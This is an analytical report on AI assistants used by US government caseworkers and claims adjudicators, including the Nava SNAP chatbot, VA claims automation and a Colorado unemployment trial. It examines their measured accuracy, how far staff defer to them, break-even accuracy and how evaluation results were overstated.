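# AI assistants for government caseworkers and budget planners: accuracy, evidence and the risk of deference

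## What government AI assistants do and how deference to them is measured

An AI assistant for government staff is software that gives an official an answer, summary, draft or recommendation but leaves the formal decision to the official. Vendors often call these products copilots. Some users are caseworkers, who advise on or decide individual claims, for example for benefits, asylum or social care. Others plan budgets, review spending or gather evidence for policy. Researchers have run a few controlled experiments on casework, but there is much less evidence on budget planning. In both kinds of work, results depend heavily on what the official does when the software is wrong.

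### One question, from prompt to advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits. These caseworkers advise clients and help them apply for benefits, while eligibility workers in government agencies make the decisions. The test included a question about whether a Californian client of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, the main US food assistance programme) can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment when the agency calculates the benefit. The answer is yes for an older client on Social Security payments, but no for a client under 60 with no legal disability.

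When a caseworker types a question into an assistant, a language model writes the reply. Developers train the model on large amounts of text. On its own, it would answer from that text, which might contain another state's rules or last year's. Many government assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds passages in chosen documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe one such tool, built by the company Nava for caseworkers, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. It searches only sources that the developers have vetted, explains the rule in plain language and links to the original. If a question is outside its scope, it should reply "I don't know the answer" or give a link.

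In an earlier prototype by Nava PBC, the model broke a question into simpler ones, used those to look up the rules, and then wrote an answer. The developers checked its answers against the rules and found the accuracy "highly variable". They then tried having the model only summarise the policy text it had retrieved.

An assistant can retrieve the right passage and still give a wrong or misleading answer. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is output that states something false or cites something nonexistent. Omission is leaving out a fact that matters to the case. For example, "yes, medical travel is deductible", with a working link to a genuine rule, misleads a healthy 35-year-old because it omits the condition about age and disability. Chen and colleagues credit the chatbot's guardrails with preventing hallucinations, which seems too strong because retrieval controls what the model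 reads, and the model can still misapply it. When Gosciak and colleagues tested Nava's chatbot on their own multiple-choice questions, it answered 85% correctly.

Sometimes a caseworker's prompt leaves out a fact the assistant needs, such as the client's age, which no search of the manual can supply. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose models on SNAP questions using marking schemes that policy experts validated, found that asking the user follow-up questions helped more than web search. Web search raised the models' average score from 28.2% to 32.7%, while follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%. With both, the top model in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%.

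The caseworker has a fluent answer and a link to the rule while the client waits. They can pass the answer on, read the rule, ask again with the client's age included, or ignore the answer and use their own judgement.

### Four kinds of task

Answering from rules, as in the travel question, is the easiest task to mark because a correct answer usually exists. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes another tool that does this, a "Policy Navigator" for SNAP caseworkers. An answer is wrong if it contradicts the rule in force for the client. Gosciak and colleagues had two quality-control experts confirm each of their correct answers. Some answers, however, depend on how a particular county office handles, say, a missed interview, and Vals AI found models weakest where nobody had published the procedure.

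File summaries are harder to check because there is no single correct summary to compare them with. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a tool sorts through a veteran's records and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor who decides the disability rating. The sheet can contain false or duplicate evidence, and it can omit a medical reading that would have settled the claim. To find an omission, somebody has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

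Drafting covers letters, inquiries to claimants and application forms. About a dozen staff at a children and families commission in Riverside County, California, have been piloting a form-filling assistant, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). An entry on a form is right or wrong, but a letter mixes facts, which a reader can check against the case, with choices of content and tone on which competent drafters differ. A letter can also be bad when the decision is good, as VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) illustrates. This audit by the department's inspector general concerns rule-based automation of survivors' benefits, not an assistant. It found that at least 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and had problems such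 as incomplete evidence summaries, while legal errors came to at least 2% of decisions.

An assistant can also recommend an action or a sum of money. VA's list of AI projects included a "Smart Ratings Recommendation" program, which would have proposed a disability rating for a processor to review and approve. In May 2026, a VA spokesperson told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that the department had paused the program indefinitely. An error here is a rating that the evidence and the law do not support. Two trained raters may differ on the same file, though, so an evaluator needs a panel of experts or the result of an appeal. Budget recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because no later figure shows how much a ministry should have received, whereas a revenue forecast can be compared with actual revenue.

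Some models only select cases for review and offer no answer, draft or proposed decision. VA's Payment Redirect Fraud model, for example, looks for changes of bank details that a thief may have made and refers them to investigators. It can miss fraud or raise false alarms, and investigators should expect many false alarms because fraud is rare. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, gives VA's estimate that one or two changes in 1,000 are fraudulent. At that rate, if the model wrongly flagged only 1% of honest changes, it would send investigators about ten honest changes for every one or two fraudulent ones.

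### Deference, and the comparison that measures its cost

Deference means accepting a tool's output without the checking needed to catch its errors, whether or not the output is correct. A caseworker who reads "yes, deductible" and passes it on to a pensioner without opening the link has deferred, even though the advice is right. If the caseworker does the same for a 35-year-old, for whom the answer is wrong, that is over-reliance, which means following the tool when it is wrong. Psychologists also call this automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting the tool when it is right.

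In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to look things up, participants who reported more trust in chatbots and more familiarity with them did worse on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Because the study covered ordinary information search rather than casework, it doesn't show that the same is true of officials, but it is a reason to test them.

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and in live use they often don't. Gosciak and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the suggestions beforehand, one correct and one incorrect for each question. They showed 94 caseworkers a mix of the two and had another 31 answer with no suggestions. The second group is essential because some people who give a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion would have got it wrong anyway.

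The arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *c* the officials' accuracy when the suggestion is correct, and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

accuracy with the tool = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

and the tool helps only if this exceeds what the officials manage without it. Take some invented numbers. Officials alone get 70% of cases right. With the tool they get 90% right after a correct suggestion and 30% after a wrong one. A tool that is right 85% of the time lifts them to 81%, which beats working alone but falls short of the tool itself. A tool that is right 60% of the time drags them down to 66%. Somewhere between lies the break-even accuracy, the share of correct suggestions above which a person does better with the tool than without it.

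So a developer who publishes a tool's accuracy gives only one of the numbers in the sum, *a*. The others depend on the people who use the tool, how much time they have and which errors it makes.

User satisfaction is a poorer guide. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for staff who handle benefit claims. The staff rated it highly, and their work compared well with historical baselines, but the gains in quality and efficiency disappeared when they were compared with a control group doing the same cases without the tool. Time saved is also a flawed measure, because officials get faster when they stop checking the tool's output. A fall in minutes per case may come from a better tool or from more deference, and timing alone cannot distinguish the two.

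Comparing similar cases that officials decide with and without the tool shows its effect on decisions. Preferably, the officials or cases that get the tool are chosen at random, and the markers don't know which decisions were made with it. Comparing this year's results with last year's is not enough, because staffing, rules and caseloads also change. But test questions in an experiment come without a backlog or a supervisor counting completed files, and those pressures probably affect how carefully people check.

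### Claims processing at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans in fiscal year 2025. Its main assistant for this work, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning to retrieve evidence. It can check whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, and it then shows the processor which requirements the veteran has met. By May 2026 it covered more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes. Paul Shute, formerly VA's director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and digesting the evidence and then giving the veteran a decision had taken about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and that making the decision itself was one of the quickest parts.

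VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early version, which drafted summary sheets for high blood pressure claims. According to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023), a news report on that audit, 37% of a first batch of 30 sheets were deficient, as were 57% of a second 30. The raters, who decide these claims, made wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the 60. That works out at about 28 deficient sheets and at least 16 wrong decisions, so over half of the deficient sheets ended in a wrong decision. Some of this was surely over-reliance, but the sample is small, and the figures do not show how many of those claims the same raters would have got wrong working from the raw records. VA has since changed the system, and its inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

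Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a House committee in April 2026 that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025, as reported in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). She also said accuracy was over 94%. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that this figure counted each medical issue separately, and that accuracy was 83.31% when counted by whole claim. Veterans presumably care more about whole-claim accuracy. The two figures are compatible, because if a claim contains three issues and raters have an independent 94% chance of getting each one right, they get the whole claim right about 83% of the time.

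Neither number isolates the tool's effect. Accuracy was near 97% in early 2022, fell to 90% by VA's account, and then recovered, while VA hired thousands of new processors, lost many of them and imposed mandatory overtime. VA also assesses its own accuracy. Lisa Van Haeren of the inspector general's office said in NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist and that her auditors find a higher error rate.

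The department's main safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a rule or design that requires a person to review the output before it takes effect. "Every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", the official Robert Orifici told a House subcommittee on 13 July 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. But an employee can sign a decision without reviewing it, and VA has had trouble with this even without AI. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) arose from an allegation that a manager in Philadelphia let one employee "blindly" approve hundreds of rating decisions a day.

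Production targets also encourage deference. Staff who miss theirs face a performance plan that can end in dismissal, NOTUS reported, and Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, said that some are "incentivized to say, 'AI said it's good, I'll just click approve.'" Debus was giving an outsider's view of the incentives, not describing approvals he had seen. Jason Anderson, who decided claims at VA until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool sped him up but was "really hit or miss". He often had to find what it had missed, which took up some of the time it had saved.

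At the July hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some VA employees report that claims technologies produce incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). She added that examiners had come to feel like unpaid software testers, and that having 2,700 fewer examiners since January 2025 made it harder to keep a human in the loop. In November, VA employees said that mistakes by an automated claims tool can delay benefits or lead to their denial (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). These accounts are good evidence that the errors reach claims, but they don't include an error rate.

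### More tools, fewer staff

By Thomas's count, VA's inventory of AI uses grew from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025. Only 28 of the 367 concern benefits processing, and VA had not yet deployed most of those. But the administration has requested $130 million for automation and AI in veterans' claims for fiscal year 2027.

Canada plans a similar combination across its federal government. Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the budget of 5 November 2026 provides $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund, and that the government remains on track to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. A new body, Digital Transformation Canada, will lead the adoption of AI across departments. It brings together Shared Services Canada, the Canadian Digital Service and other units, according to the office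 of the Prime Minister of Canada. The fund is for information technology projects in general, so probably only part of it will go to assistants. Budzinski's worry about VA applies here too, because each remaining official will have less time to check the software's output unless the tools save more work than the departing staff used to do.

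## Benefits advice in Los Angeles: how chatbot errors change caseworkers' answers

Managers at Veterans Affairs have no easy way to count the mistakes their staff catch, but researchers can count them by planting errors in an experiment. Gosciak and colleagues did this with 125 benefits caseworkers between May and July 2025. A control group saw no chatbot suggestions, and most of the other caseworkers saw at least one incorrect suggestion.

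The caseworkers came from more than 30 nonprofits and had about four years of experience on average. A third of them had taken part in a pilot of Nava's chatbot, which inspired the experiment.

### How the test worked

To develop the questions, the researchers first searched US Department of Agriculture data for 2017 to 2022 on errors that reviewers found in SNAP cases. They looked for frequent errors by agencies rather than clients, such as misapplying a shelter deduction or ignoring wages that a client had reported. They then prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write scenario questions about each type of error, with four or five possible answers. Experts who had audited SNAP cases in two states revised the questions and identified the correct answers, and at least two of them confirmed each one. This produced 770 questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. For 25 of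 them, the correct answer depends on the client's circumstances, as with the deduction for medical travel.

Each caseworker answered 45 questions from a pool of 89. The researchers asked them not to use Google, a chatbot or any other outside help. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to the control group and showed the other 94 a suggestion beside every question. Each suggestion appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

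The wrong suggestions were errors that AI models had actually made. The researchers put the questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using the instructions from Nava's chatbot, and varied the randomness of the output to get a range of answers. With the auditors' help, they selected the most helpful correct answer to each question and the most plausible wrong answer, if the models had produced one. They used wrong answers for only 35 of the 89 questions.

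The researchers set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot by switching suggestions between correct and wrong. There were ten levels, from 53% accuracy (21 of 45 suggestions wrong) to 100%. Of the 94 caseworkers, 51 had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, while each of the seven lower levels had only five to eight people.

### Results

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. Those whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57%, those with an 80% to 93% accurate chatbot scored 73%, and those with a chatbot at 96% or above scored 76%. The average across all 94 caseworkers who received suggestions was 70%, a gain of 21 percentage points.

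These averages don't show the effect of a wrong suggestion on a single question, so Gosciak and colleagues looked at only the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show. Caseworkers got 38% of these right on their own, 73% after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. (The paper's text puts the drop from a wrong suggestion at 18 points, but its chart and regression table both give 19.5.) Wrong suggestions therefore cut the share of correct answers by about half, to slightly below what random guessing would give.

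The loss was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to 30%. On four questions of the medical-travel type, whose answers depend on facts such as age, disability or self-employment, caseworkers were right 33% of the time alone, 68% after a correct suggestion and 7% after a wrong one. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate, but an adviser who knows the client ought to be able to improve on the software's answers to such questions, and caseworkers rarely did.

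The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. After the test they estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct, and their estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with the actual share. They agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones, and their behaviour changed little during the test. The more often a person had agreed with earlier suggestions, the more likely they were to agree with the next one, which looks more like a personal habit than a judgement about each answer.

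The caseworkers who thought most highly of their chatbot also scored best. This makes sense because even the worst chatbot, at 53%, was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker. In this test, caseworkers who followed the suggestions more often therefore tended to score higher, whatever their reason for following them.

The suggestions did not measurably save time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. In real use, caseworkers would also need time to write the prompt, and perhaps to rewrite it.

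### The under-reliance plateau

When the chatbot's suggestions were all correct, caseworkers scored 65% on hard questions, although they would have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau". People's accuracy stays below the chatbot's, and improvements to the chatbot bring smaller and smaller gains.

The shortfall is well supported, since the gap between 65% and 100% is clear without a statistical model. The levelling-off is less certain. An appendix also reports a straight-line fit, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.565 points to the caseworker's score. For the average chatbot in the low, medium and high bands, that line predicts scores of about 57%, 71% and 77%. The caseworkers scored 57%, 73% and 76%. With 17 people in the middle band, differences of that size could easily be chance. A straight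 line also leaves a large shortfall at the highest chatbot accuracy, because people reject a fair share of correct suggestions at every level of chatbot quality.

The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of trust. Inattention probably isn't the main cause. Although 37% of the participants failed a check in the middle of the test that told them to pick an answer they would not normally choose, those who passed it scored 77% with the best chatbots, almost the same as the whole group.

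The label "under-reliance" also depends on hindsight. On average, the caseworkers believed that 76% of the suggestions were correct and reported using 70% of them. Someone who thinks a tool is wrong a quarter of the time has good reason to reject some of its suggestions, and the caseworkers with a perfect chatbot had no way of knowing it was perfect.

Suppose caseworkers answer 100 questions like the 35 above with a chatbot that is 85% accurate. They would give about 23 wrong answers after correct suggestions and 12 after wrong ones. Without the chatbot, they would have answered about three of those 12 correctly. The researchers conclude that unused correct suggestions are the "much larger problem", and in terms of averages they are right. The three errors still deserve separate attention, because in those cases a client would have received bad advice instead of good advice because of the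 chatbot.

### Break-even accuracy

The same results make it possible to work out how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. Keep *a*, *c* and *w* from the earlier formula, and let *h* be the caseworkers' accuracy alone. With the tool they score *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*. Setting this equal to *h* and solving for *a* gives

break-even accuracy = (*h* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Gosciak and colleagues do not make this calculation. The last column of the table is a new one, worked from their results.

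| Questions | Alone (*h*) | After a correct suggestion (*c*) | After a wrong suggestion (*w*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45, so the chatbot had to be right more than four times for every error to help overall. On hard questions, unaided caseworkers did no better than chance, so wrong suggestions could do little harm, and a chatbot that was wrong four times out of five would still have helped slightly.

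I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the easy row is based on only four questions. The researchers also exaggerated the contrast by labelling questions easy or hard according to how the control group did on them, with an average of about 16 answers per question. Some questions will have been labelled easy because the few people who saw them happened to know the answer, which inflates *h* in the easy group. Chance will likewise have lowered *h* in the hard group. The true break-even points are probably closer together than 81% and 17%.

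The formula also assumes that *c* and *w* stay the same however accurate the chatbot is. This seems about right within the test. Once the researchers controlled for whether a particular suggestion was correct and how hard the question was, the chatbot's overall accuracy had no detectable effect on the answer. That could change over months of work, since caseworkers who have had to apologise to several clients for the chatbot's mistakes may stop trusting it altogether.

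The straight line from the appendix gives a rough cross-check. It reaches the unaided score at a chatbot accuracy of about 48%, just below the lowest level the researchers tested. That figure covers the full test, not only the 35 harder-than-average questions. For questions of this kind overall, a chatbot that is right more than about half the time seems to be better than no chatbot.

The test compared the chatbot with no help at all, ruling out the sources caseworkers normally use. Of these caseworkers, 63% use Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions, and others call a colleague or open the policy manual. With those sources, *h* would surely be higher. If, for illustration, looking things up raised unaided accuracy on hard questions from 22% to 50% and changed nothing else, the break-even point would rise from 17% to about 68%. But caseworkers could also look up doubtful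 suggestions, which would raise *w* and lower the break-even point. The experiment doesn't show how these effects balance.

The questions were also deliberately hard, and the caseworkers said that only about half resembled situations they meet day to day. A normal week contains more easy questions than this test did, and wrong suggestions do the most damage on easy questions.

Finally, the participants advise clients but don't decide claims. If bad advice leads a client to claim a deduction that the rules don't allow, an eligibility worker may still catch the error, but if it persuades an eligible client not to apply, the agency has no application to review. An average score counts these two errors equally. The results also may not carry over to officials who decide claims, such as the state adjudicators in a Colorado trial.

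### Nava's chatbot outside the experiment

The suggestions in the test cited no sources. Nava's actual chatbot does cite sources, and its developers put a good deal of work into making the citations reliable. The chatbot retrieves passages from the thousands of pages of official policy documents that caseworkers train on. The language model then gives a plain summary and lists the documents and paragraph numbers it used.

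According to Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, the program, rather than the model, supplies the quotations by copying the numbered paragraphs directly from the source. It places them under the summary with a link. This sensible design nearly rules out made-up quotations, but the summary can still be wrong, and the model can still point to a genuine paragraph that doesn't answer the question.

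When Gosciak and colleagues rewrote their 89 multiple-choice questions without the four answer options, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 85% to 76%. In many of the failures, the chatbot focused on a minor detail and didn't answer the question. Caseworkers don't type in answer options when they ask a question, so 76% is the better estimate of the accuracy they would get.

The break-even formula implies that a chatbot with 76% accuracy would raise scores on hard questions from 22% to about 55% and lower scores on easy questions from 75% to 72%. The estimate for easy questions is probably too low. The researchers had wrong suggestions for only four of roughly 30 easy questions, which suggests that models seldom fail on them, so the chatbot's accuracy on easy questions is likely to be well above its average. Wrong answers to easy questions may be rare, but caseworkers have difficulty rejecting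 them.

### The 14-week pilot

Nava tested the chatbot with 61 caseworkers in their real work at six organisations in Los Angeles County. It was built into the Benefit Navigator, a web tool from the nonprofit Amplifi that caseworkers use to check which benefits a client might get. Chen and colleagues report that about 65% of the caseworkers chose to use it, submitting an average of 14 prompts each over the 14 weeks, or one a week. Use declined during the pilot. It was higher at organisations that did rapid intake than at those that managed cases over a long period, and the heaviest users worked at sites that took training seriously and kept reminding people about the tool.

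Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists the reasons caseworkers gave for not using the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred the official website. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines, which clients often need the same day. Caseworkers worried about outdated rules and wanted a date on every answer.

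The low use would be encouraging if caseworkers opened the chatbot only when they were stuck, because it helps most on hard questions and can hurt on easy ones. But they also told Nava PBC that they used it to double-check steps and required documents before advising a client. When caseworkers double-check something they already know, they are in the situation where the experiment found the largest losses from a wrong suggestion.

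Opinions of the tool were mixed. Asked how likely they were to recommend it on a scale of 0 to 10, respondents gave a median answer of 8. The Net Promoter Score, which is the share answering 9 or 10 minus the share answering 0 to 6, was 11. Since 40% answered 9 or 10, about 29% must have answered 6 or lower. The chatbot's answers were written at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, easier than the policy manuals but above the recommended 8th grade. Chen and colleagues found hints that the tool reduced the strain of learning the rules, but they call the evidence inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey.

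### Where the 40% comes from

The most widely repeated figure from this work is Chen and colleagues' estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy "by an average of 40%". Their summary gives no calculation, but the number is almost certainly a relative change. A rise from 49% to 70% is 21 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 43%. Among the caseworkers who passed the attention check, the same calculation gives 42%. An increase of 40 percentage points would mean that caseworkers using the chatbot got nearly nine in ten questions right, when they got seven in ten.

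This figure is also an average over chatbots that the researchers invented, and more than half of those were close to perfect. The real chatbot was 76% accurate on open questions. At that accuracy, the straight line in the appendix implies a gain of about 16 points, or roughly a third. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that caseworkers consult the chatbot on every question, when in the pilot they consulted it about once a week.

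Later accounts tend to leave out these qualifications. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes the 40% as an early pilot result and a gain in "decision accuracy", but it came from the experiment, in which nobody used the live chatbot or decided a claim. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the evaluation, adds that the tool reduced learning costs, a finding the evaluators call inconclusive. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the benefit is greatest for newer staff, whereas the paper on the experiment found that years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Nava has now released the software for any agency to adapt, so officials elsewhere may well rely on the 40% when deciding whether to adopt it. They would do better to ask how accurate their own version is on open questions,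 and what their staff do when it is wrong.

### Citations, confidence scores and warnings

Gosciak and colleagues discuss several ways to help caseworkers use a chatbot better. Each might make caseworkers better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, or might only change how much they trust the tool in general. With a chatbot that is 85% accurate, raising *c* by ten points adds 8.5 points to the overall score, while raising *w* by ten points adds only 1.5. So a change that only increased trust could raise the overall score while making caseworkers worse at catching errors, and an agency that looked only at that score would consider the change a success.

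Citations are the most promising of the proposals, because a caseworker can use them to find the right answer. If the chatbot wrote that medical travel is deductible and printed the rule underneath, a caseworker could see the condition about age and disability without clicking anything. Earlier research cited in the paper found that citations increase people's trust in a chatbot's answers. More trust could reduce under-reliance but worsen over-reliance, depending on whether people read the citations. In the pilot, caseworkers told Nava PBC that they liked seeing where an answer came from, and one trusted the chatbot more than Google because Google might return information that was years out of date. These comments don't show that they checked the sources. The researchers have announced follow-up work on whether citations improve accuracy as well as trust. Ideally, it would include some citations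 that are genuine but irrelevant.

A confidence score would show the caseworker how likely each answer is to be correct. To be useful it has to be well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Even then, according to the paper, such scores may not improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. Caseworkers and the chatbot do seem to make similar mistakes here. Of the 35 questions with wrong suggestions, the control group found 20 hard and only four easy. A low score on a hard question gives the caseworker reason to doubt the chatbot but no better answer. It would be more useful on the rare easy question that the chatbot gets wrong, provided that the model is less confident there.

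General warnings that the chatbot can make mistakes seem to be a weaker remedy. The paper cites limited evidence that they work and some evidence that they also reduce trust in accurate information. Since these caseworkers already reject many correct suggestions, such a warning could easily cause more wrong answers than it prevents. Telling caseworkers the chatbot's measured accuracy might work better, because their own estimates were unrelated to its actual accuracy. But the developer would have to choose an honest figure, and for Nava's tool 76% is more honest than 85%.

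The paper also suggests that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. I find this hard to reconcile with its results unless the agency provides an alternative, because unaided caseworkers were close to guessing on hard questions. A ban would protect clients only if caseworkers had time to read the manual or an expert to call.

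### A tool that fills in the form

Nava's newer form-filling assistant raises a similar problem. According to Nava PBC's *Form-Filling Assistant*, the software goes through several databases and benefit portals on its own and completes the application forms. The caseworker then reviews the result, adds what is missing and submits it. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, a wrong entry in a form goes to the agency unless somebody changes it.

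The developers have built in some of the remedies discussed above. Route Fifty reported that the tool flags each field it fills and explains why it chose the data, to encourage caseworkers to check before they approve. It also scans the form at the start and lists the missing information, so the caseworker can ask for a medical record early. The latest version hides the details of what the software is doing unless the user opens them, because staff found them distracting while they talked to clients. This is reasonable during the conversation, but it leaves more of the checking to the end. And if the software fills most of the form, most fields will be flagged, so the flags won't do much to help the caseworker find an incorrect entry.

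In March 2026, First 5 Riverside County's *Approve Contract with Nava PBC for Form-Filling Agent Pilot* (2026) asked the county's commissioners for up to $175,000 to continue the trial and evaluate it properly. It based the request on staff preference and early signs that the tool helped their work. The pilot has since ended, and Nava PBC's *Nava Labs Demo Day* invited people to an online presentation of the results on 27 August. Neither document gives an error rate. The useful numbers would be the share of fields the tool fills in wrongly and the share of those errors that caseworkers correct before they submit the form. Nava could measure the second as the Los Angeles experiment did, by planting errors in practice forms and counting how many remain.

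## Unemployment claims in Colorado: a trial with state adjudicators

Colorado's adjudicators decide claims, unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, who advise clients. Magesh and colleagues gave eight of these adjudicators an assistant for unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. The assistant drafted the questions that an adjudicator sends to the worker and the employer when the file isn't enough to decide the claim, but it did not recommend decisions.

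### How an adjudicator decides a disputed claim

Ho, Martin and colleagues describe how adjudicators decide unemployment claims in *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025). A worker files a claim and explains how the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who can dispute that account. The adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough during the qualifying period and whether the worker was at fault for losing the job. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator has to ask one or both sides more questions, and the replies can take weeks. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge.

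The first accounts often contain little detail. On the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Employer Separation Form*, the employer ticks one reason, such as "quit" or "discharge", and explains it in no more than one sentence. A worker who leaves voluntarily can lose her benefits, but in *Delgado v ICAO* (2026), the Colorado Court of Appeals repeated the rule that someone who quits in the reasonable belief that dismissal is imminent has not left voluntarily. If an employer writes "She resigned on Friday", the adjudicator therefore needs to ask the worker why she resigned and the employer whether anybody had told her she was about to lose her job.

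Poor questions lead to another round of letters or a wrong decision, and they can also lower the state's score in a federal audit. The US Department of Labor samples 60 to 100 decisions per state each quarter and marks them down for inadequate fact-finding, misapplied law or a thin explanation. At least 75% of the sample should pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met that standard only 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019.

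### How the tool drafts questions

Before building anything, the researchers watched adjudicators at work. Many kept their own banks of questions, for example in Excel. They searched for a suitable question, pasted it into the case system and edited it to fit the claim. Newer staff took a long time to learn which questions to ask.

With the tool, the adjudicator reads the worker's claim and the employer's response on one screen, then chooses whether to question the worker, the employer, both or neither. One language model suggests topics based on the same material, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator selects topics and can type further instructions, for example to cover another issue or ask fewer questions. Another model then drafts the questions. Each appears in its own text box, and the adjudicator can edit or delete questions and add new ones.

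Colorado's agency required all claimants' data to stay inside its own secure computing environment, which ruled out the leading commercial models because they run on outside servers. The researchers needed an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run the model on their own machines. They chose Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on the agency's past claims.

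The agency had records of more than 3.3 million job-separation issues since January 2022, including the questions adjudicators had asked. But training the model also required examples of instructions, which adjudicators had never had to write. So the researchers gave larger open-weight models a claim and the real questions, and had them write an instruction that could have produced those questions, such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11". They then trained the small model on 46,000 examples to write the questions from the claim and the instruction. They used a similar method to build the model that suggests topics.

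Rushed adjudicators sometimes write vague questions, so the researchers used only claims handled by adjudicators whom managers had identified as among the most experienced. They also had a larger model improve the grammar and make the questions more specific. The tool therefore imitates what these adjudicators tend to ask. The researchers did not select questions by whether they had led to a correct decision, which would have been much harder to establish.

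### The trial

The researchers drew 200 past claims from 94,279 that began with a worker quitting, and excluded any that the eight participants had originally handled. They assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator drafted questions for ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, which is valuable because adjudicators differ a good deal from one another. One participant was promoted midway and didn't finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

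Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared 1,598 pairs of drafts, each pair for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Besides the drafts from the trial, they saw questionnaires written by the model alone and historical questionnaires that the agency had sent.

The claims were old, so nobody answered the new questions. The trial could show whether reviewers thought the questions were better, but not whether better questions would have led to quicker or more accurate decisions.

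### Satisfied users, no measurable gain

Adjudicators drafted their questions 4 seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the tool is unlikely to save more than about a minute per claim on average. It may have sped up some claims that were already quick by helping adjudicators confirm that little was missing. On complex claims, adjudicators used the time they gained to edit the draft so that it focused on the details that mattered.

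With the tool, the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, so workers and employers would have had slightly more to answer. Adjudicators sent follow-up questions in 87% of claims both with and without the tool, so it didn't lead them to question people they would otherwise have left alone. In 750 comparisons, reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool, so the longer questionnaires brought no detectable gain in quality.

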